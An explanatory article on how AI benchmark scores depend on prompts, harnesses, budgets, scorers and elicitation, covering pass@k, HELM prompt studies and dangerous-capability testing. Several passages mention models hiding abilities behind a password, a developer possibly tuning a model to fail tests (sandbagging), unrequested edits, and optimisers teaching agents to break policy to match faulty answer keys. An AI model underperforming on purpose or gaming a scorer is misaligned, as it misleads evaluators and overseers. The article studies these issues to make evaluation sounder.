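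Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure that makes the standard explicit. Cover@τ is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least a fraction τ of the time. Pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all values of τ:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

With one attempt, every success-rate threshold τ has the same weight. With 64 attempts, half the weight falls on thresholds below 1.1%. In tests on unfamiliar mathematics problems, a model without reinforcement learning solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. For the best model trained with it, the figures were 33.6% and 23.3%.

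A single success is valuable when a program can recognise it. A developer can keep the one correct solution out of 64 and use it to train the model, which is why Kim and colleagues care about coverage. A customer who wants a refund gets one attempt. For such cases, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which replaces the bracket in the estimate of pass@k with

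$$\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of them at least once but only 10.9% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, at 66.5%, and solved 47.5% every time. If an optimiser made the Qwen model succeed every time on the tasks it now solves only sometimes, its pass@20 would stay at 89.4%, but its pass@1 would rise from 51.7% to 89.4%.

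## What does an optimised score say about a model?

An agent benchmark score always depends on the model, harness, budget and scorer together. Changing any one of them can change the score as much as a good optimiser does.

The harness can include safeguards as well as prompts and tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos solved 60.9% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks and Fable 55.8%. The gap is only about two standard errors, but the previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, differed in the same direction, scoring 88.0% and 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a table from R&D World (2026). Fable 5 scored lower because a safety classifier sometimes handed its work to an older model partway through a task.

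The budget matters just as much. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came top of an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, points out that this took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Someone who needs an answer within a minute can't get that level of performance. More computation doesn't always help, though. Fable 5.1's score on the coding benchmark FrontierCode peaked at medium reasoning effort, because at higher settings the model sometimes made small edits that nobody had requested.

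The choice of scorer can matter more than either. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% with partial credit and 39.6% under strict scoring. Scorers can also be wrong. Princeton HAL keeps only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench airline tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page. The other 24 had problems such as incorrect answer keys, ambiguous instructions, or expected answers that broke the airline's policy. An optimiser working on all 50 could raise its score by teaching the agent to break the policy where the answer key does.

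A prompt may also depend on the software it was written for. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code? (2025)* describes instructions optimised with DSPy, the framework that includes MIPROv2. DSPy's developers warned that such instructions can work less well outside DSPy because they rely on how DSPy calls the model.

### Should every model get the same prompt?

A buyer who wants to know which of two models is better could give both the same prompt, or optimise a prompt for each.

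The argument for using a common prompt is that it treats all models equally. No developer can move up the ranking by spending more on tuning, and anyone can add a new model without running a search. A common prompt also suits users who will write an ordinary prompt and not tune it. Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a widely used collection of benchmarks, uses simple prompts on the view that models should work without "model-specific incantations".

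The same prompt may suit one model better than another. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), written for evaluators by a network of nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends always scoring every model the same way but choosing the prompt according to the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to find out what a model can do, a score from a prompt that works badly with that model is weak evidence of its ability.

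Optimising a prompt for each model shows what each can do for a user who works on the prompt. The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same optimisation budget, and the test then measures the optimiser as well as the model.

### What happened when researchers reran HELM

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, compared these approaches on six models and seven HELM benchmarks, covering general reasoning, mathematics and medicine. They tried five kinds of prompt. The optimisers used separate search and validation questions and never saw the test questions. The table shows average test scores for three of the five:

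| | HELM's standard prompt | Same instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | MIPROv2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

With the best kind of prompt for each model, scores rose by about six points on average. Nearly all of this gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which needs no optimiser. HELM's standard prompt asks for an answer without such reasoning. This was a small handicap for o3 Mini, which reasons before answering anyway, and a large one for the others, so the prompt favoured o3 Mini even though every model received the same one. Replacing it with a better common prompt raised scores as much, on average, as running MIPROv2.

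Aali and colleagues stress that the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. Some of these changes are convincing. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from three points behind Gemini to more than six points ahead. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, o3 Mini's 13-point lead over Claude disappeared. Others could be luck. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in many subjects, o3 Mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude to 2.2 points behind, but each score has a margin of error of about three points. Choosing each model's best prompt by its test score also adds a little selection bias.

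Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the six models ranked in the same order with all five kinds of prompt, but the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 23 points with the standard prompt to 13 with MIPROv2.

Using the same optimiser for every model also favoured some models over others. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o with MIPROv2's prompts but 3.7 points lower with GEPA's. MIPROv2 also lowered Llama's score on this benchmark from 64.7% to 56.5%, although asking for step-by-step reasoning had raised it to 68.5%. MIPROv2 had only 35 search and 35 validation questions for MMLU-Pro, and Aali and colleagues ran each search once. A prompt optimised for a model is therefore only the best that one search found, and the model might score much higher with another.

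A ranking would be most informative if it reported each model's score with both a sensible common prompt and a prompt optimised for that model on an equal budget. If the order is the same under both conditions, the choice of prompt doesn't matter much. If it differs, the more relevant ranking for a buyer is the one whose condition is closer to how they will use the model. Cost is not a serious obstacle for short questions, since each of Aali and colleagues' searches cost less than $10, but a search on long agent tasks can cost far more.

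### Agents respond unequally too

The HELM tests involve short answers and no tools. Evidence for agents is more scattered, but it also shows that changing the prompt or harness can help one model much more than another. *SABER (2025)* adds a check before any action that changes data, such as cancelling a booking, and clears old material from the agent's context. On τ-bench, this raised Qwen3-Thinking's scores by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks, and Claude's by 9% and 7%. If Claude started ahead, this harness would narrow the gap between the two models.

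Rewording a prompt can have similar effects. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* rates how well agents keep their accuracy when their prompts are reworded. The eight most robust agents have ratings from 0.84 to 0.98. If a rating is the share of accuracy that an agent keeps, three agents that start at 78.5%, 80.8% and 83.1% would all fall to about 77%.

Comparing models is unfair when only one gets a tailored prompt. The software company Quesma had Claude rewrite the telecom policy in τ²-bench so that a smaller model could follow it more easily. According to Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark* post, GPT-5 Mini's score rose by 22%. This is useful to anyone who plans to deploy GPT-5 Mini, but comparing its new score with rivals' scores on the original policy would give it an unfair advantage. Similarly, Aali and colleagues used MIPROv2 to raise Qwen3 4B's score on IFEval, a test of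 following instructions, from 65.4% to 78.8%. That is close to GPT-4o's 81.7%, but GPT-4o's score came from the public leaderboard, with no optimised prompt.

### What developers disclose

Tables in launch announcements often mix conditions in this way. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in one week of September 2026. Many of the competitors' scores came from public leaderboards or the competitors' own announcements. Marie accepts reused scores if the source is clear and the conditions match. But a developer may tune the setup for its new model and compare the result with rivals' scores that are older or were obtained at lower effort.

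Some of the figures for the same model differ enormously:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Marie attributes the differences to some combination of benchmark version, harness, tools, budget and scoring. Both companies put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, but by 7.3 points in one case and 3.6 in the other. The order was the same in both tables, even though one model's score was nearly twice as high in one table as in the other, and the other model's was more than twice as high. Comparing Opus 5's score from one table with GPT-5.6 Sol's from the other would have put either Opus 5 ahead by 30.7 points or GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by 19.8, depending on which table was used for which model.

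Developers also use different harnesses on the same benchmark. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page of notes on the benchmark, lists 82% for Claude Mythos Preview in a standard harness, Terminus-2, and 75.1% for GPT-5.4 in a specialised OpenAI harness. In R&D World's table for version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, less than one point behind Fable 5. That gap is smaller than one task out of 89, so the table can't show which model is better.

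Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more informative than most of the tables Marie describes. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it lists the harness (a stripped-down mode of Claude Code), the reasoning effort, the number of trials per task and the standard error. It also shows that Anthropic's results for two older models are within 2.5 points of those on the public leaderboard. But its score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Codex, so each model was still tested in its own developer's harness. Anthropic says the harness affects scores less in the latest version of the benchmark.

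The card also describes changes to other tests. Anthropic corrected the wording of 31 of the 71 problems in a physics benchmark. It also dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in a programming benchmark and removed that benchmark's six-hour time limit. For the research benchmark DRACO, it replaced the original judging model, which was no longer available. DRACO's creators had found that a different judging model could shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking, and Anthropic therefore warns readers not to compare its DRACO scores with the original ones. These changes are reasonable, but each makes the benchmark's name a less complete description of the test.

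Benchmark owners can take some of these choices away from developers. The company Proximal runs every model on its FrontierSWE benchmark in its own harness, with maximum reasoning effort and five trials per task. Cursor also uses its own harness for CursorBench, the one from its coding product. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard includes results from different harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, so it ranks combinations of model and harness. A single harness makes models easier to compare, but it can suit one model better than another, as HELM's standard prompt did.

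No single score suits every purpose. On FrontierCode, Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief and avoid unnecessary comments reduced its unrequested edits. Anthropic reported the model's score without this instruction because the official test doesn't include it. That was the right choice for a ranking, but the official score probably understates what the model can do for a developer who can add that sentence to a prompt.

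### How much could the model do at most?

The same understatement is more serious when evaluators test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A default prompt shows what a casual user would get, but a determined attacker may spend weeks looking for a better prompt.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for active elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of a model. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one with public weights, can retrain it. If a model is widely available, many users will try prompts and tools that no evaluator thought of. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping the underlying ability, which is harder to keep up when an evaluator is trying to make the model succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol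 for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models makes this a commitment. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, including work on prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights). The elicitation must match both what the relevant misusers could do and how the model will ordinarily be used. These conditions can differ greatly, so one model may need several scores. The code also calls for enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests.

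Evaluators also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Without it, they may measure the safeguards instead of the model's abilities. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

Developers disclose these efforts in different forms, which makes them hard to compare. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers published with the code's requirement. For example, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and success within five attempts in some tests of biological and similar risks. These are different budgets, and a score from either kind of test would mean little without its budget.

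### Repairing failures, but not all of them

METR's guidelines describe how to make such an estimate. Evaluators improve the agent on one set of tasks, the "dev suite", and then score it on a separate test set. How they treat a failure depends on its cause:

- Some failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The agent refuses, gets a simple format wrong or gives up with most of its budget left. Evaluators may repair these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
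- Other failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point. Evaluators try to reduce them on the dev suite, but any that remain in the test count as failures.
- In between are faults whose remedy helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators may repair these during the test, or do their best on the dev suite and accept the rest.

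Evaluators repair failures on test tasks because an attacker would fix a formatting error in minutes, and counting that error as a lack of ability would make the model look safer than it is. In a study of optimisers, the same repairs would be cheating. Because the repairs give evaluators a lot of discretion, METR recommends that a third party read the transcripts and check that the evaluators classified every remaining failure correctly. METR describes its categories as informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

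A developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards benefits from a dangerous-capability score that is too low, which is the reverse of the incentive on a leaderboard. If excluding or rerunning trials significantly lowers the score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

Strong elicitation isn't always necessary. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that a weak or easy test is acceptable as long as the developer tests properly by the time a model reaches a dangerous level. A weak test can also be enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold, since better elicitation would only strengthen that result, but showing that a model has not crossed it is much harder.

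### Two errors in opposite directions

NAAIMES warns evaluators about both under-elicitation and overfitting. They have different causes and remedies:

| | Under-elicitation | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | A weak prompt, missing tools or too small a budget | A prompt that suits the search tasks or the scorer |
| Effect on the estimate | Too low | Too high, if the score comes from the search tasks |
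| Warning sign | Many failures with an easy fix | A much lower score on the test tasks, or different kinds of failure there |
| Remedy | Search harder, add tools, fine-tune the model | Score the final version on unseen tasks |

Both errors can affect the same test. A prompt full of narrow rules can do worse on new tasks than a plainer one, as happened when the classification harness with the rule about label length was tested on bank customers' requests. The score on new tasks then underestimates the model's ability. METR suggests that evaluators who suspect this also test a version of the agent that is less closely fitted to the dev suite.

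Suppose a developer will add safeguards if its model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 35% with a default prompt. With a prompt found by a long search, it solves 62% of the tasks used in the search and 45% of 100 unseen ones. The default score underestimates the model's ability and the search score overestimates it, so 45% is the best of the three estimates. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%, so the model may already be over the threshold.

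The attempt budget adds further uncertainty. The 45% is for a single attempt, but an attacker may be able to make five and recognise a success. Five independent attempts could solve anywhere from 45% of the tasks, if the model always succeeds on the same ones, to 95%, if it has an equal chance on each, so readers need to know how many attempts the evaluators allowed. A full record of the search helps against both errors because it shows how hard the evaluators tried and how many candidates they chose from.

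NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to log every change to the prompt, the reason for it and its effect. It permits automatic prompt optimisation as long as the tasks used are separate from those in the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the total for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It leaves problems specific to agent tests to other guidance. On an 89-task agent benchmark, the final evaluation would have only 18 to 27 tasks, and a score of 60% would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. For a benchmark this small, writing more test tasks would help more than adjusting the percentages.

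### A floor, not a ceiling

A well-tested optimised score shows that the model can do at least this well, within the margin of error, on tasks like these with the same harness and budget. A better prompt may still exist, because an optimiser tries only a few dozen of a practically unlimited number of candidates.

Some abilities may also not appear with any prompt the evaluators try. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have found hidden abilities in models long after release. To test elicitation methods, the researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Combinations of prompting techniques, such as giving worked examples and writing the start of the model's answer, worked reasonably well on some models. Other models had an additional kind of training that made the ability harder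 to recover, and on these only fine-tuning and training against refusals succeeded, according to the researchers' summary. The results don't show how often ordinary models have hidden abilities, because these models were trained to have them, but they do show that a thorough prompt search can miss an ability that a modest amount of training would reveal.

Evaluators therefore add a safety margin. METR (2025) includes one in its template for complying with the European code, along with state-of-the-art elicitation. Nobody has a formula for how large the margin should be, since it has to cover prompts, tools and training methods that don't exist yet. In its earlier guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Because they may have missed one, METR suggests having another team try to beat the score.
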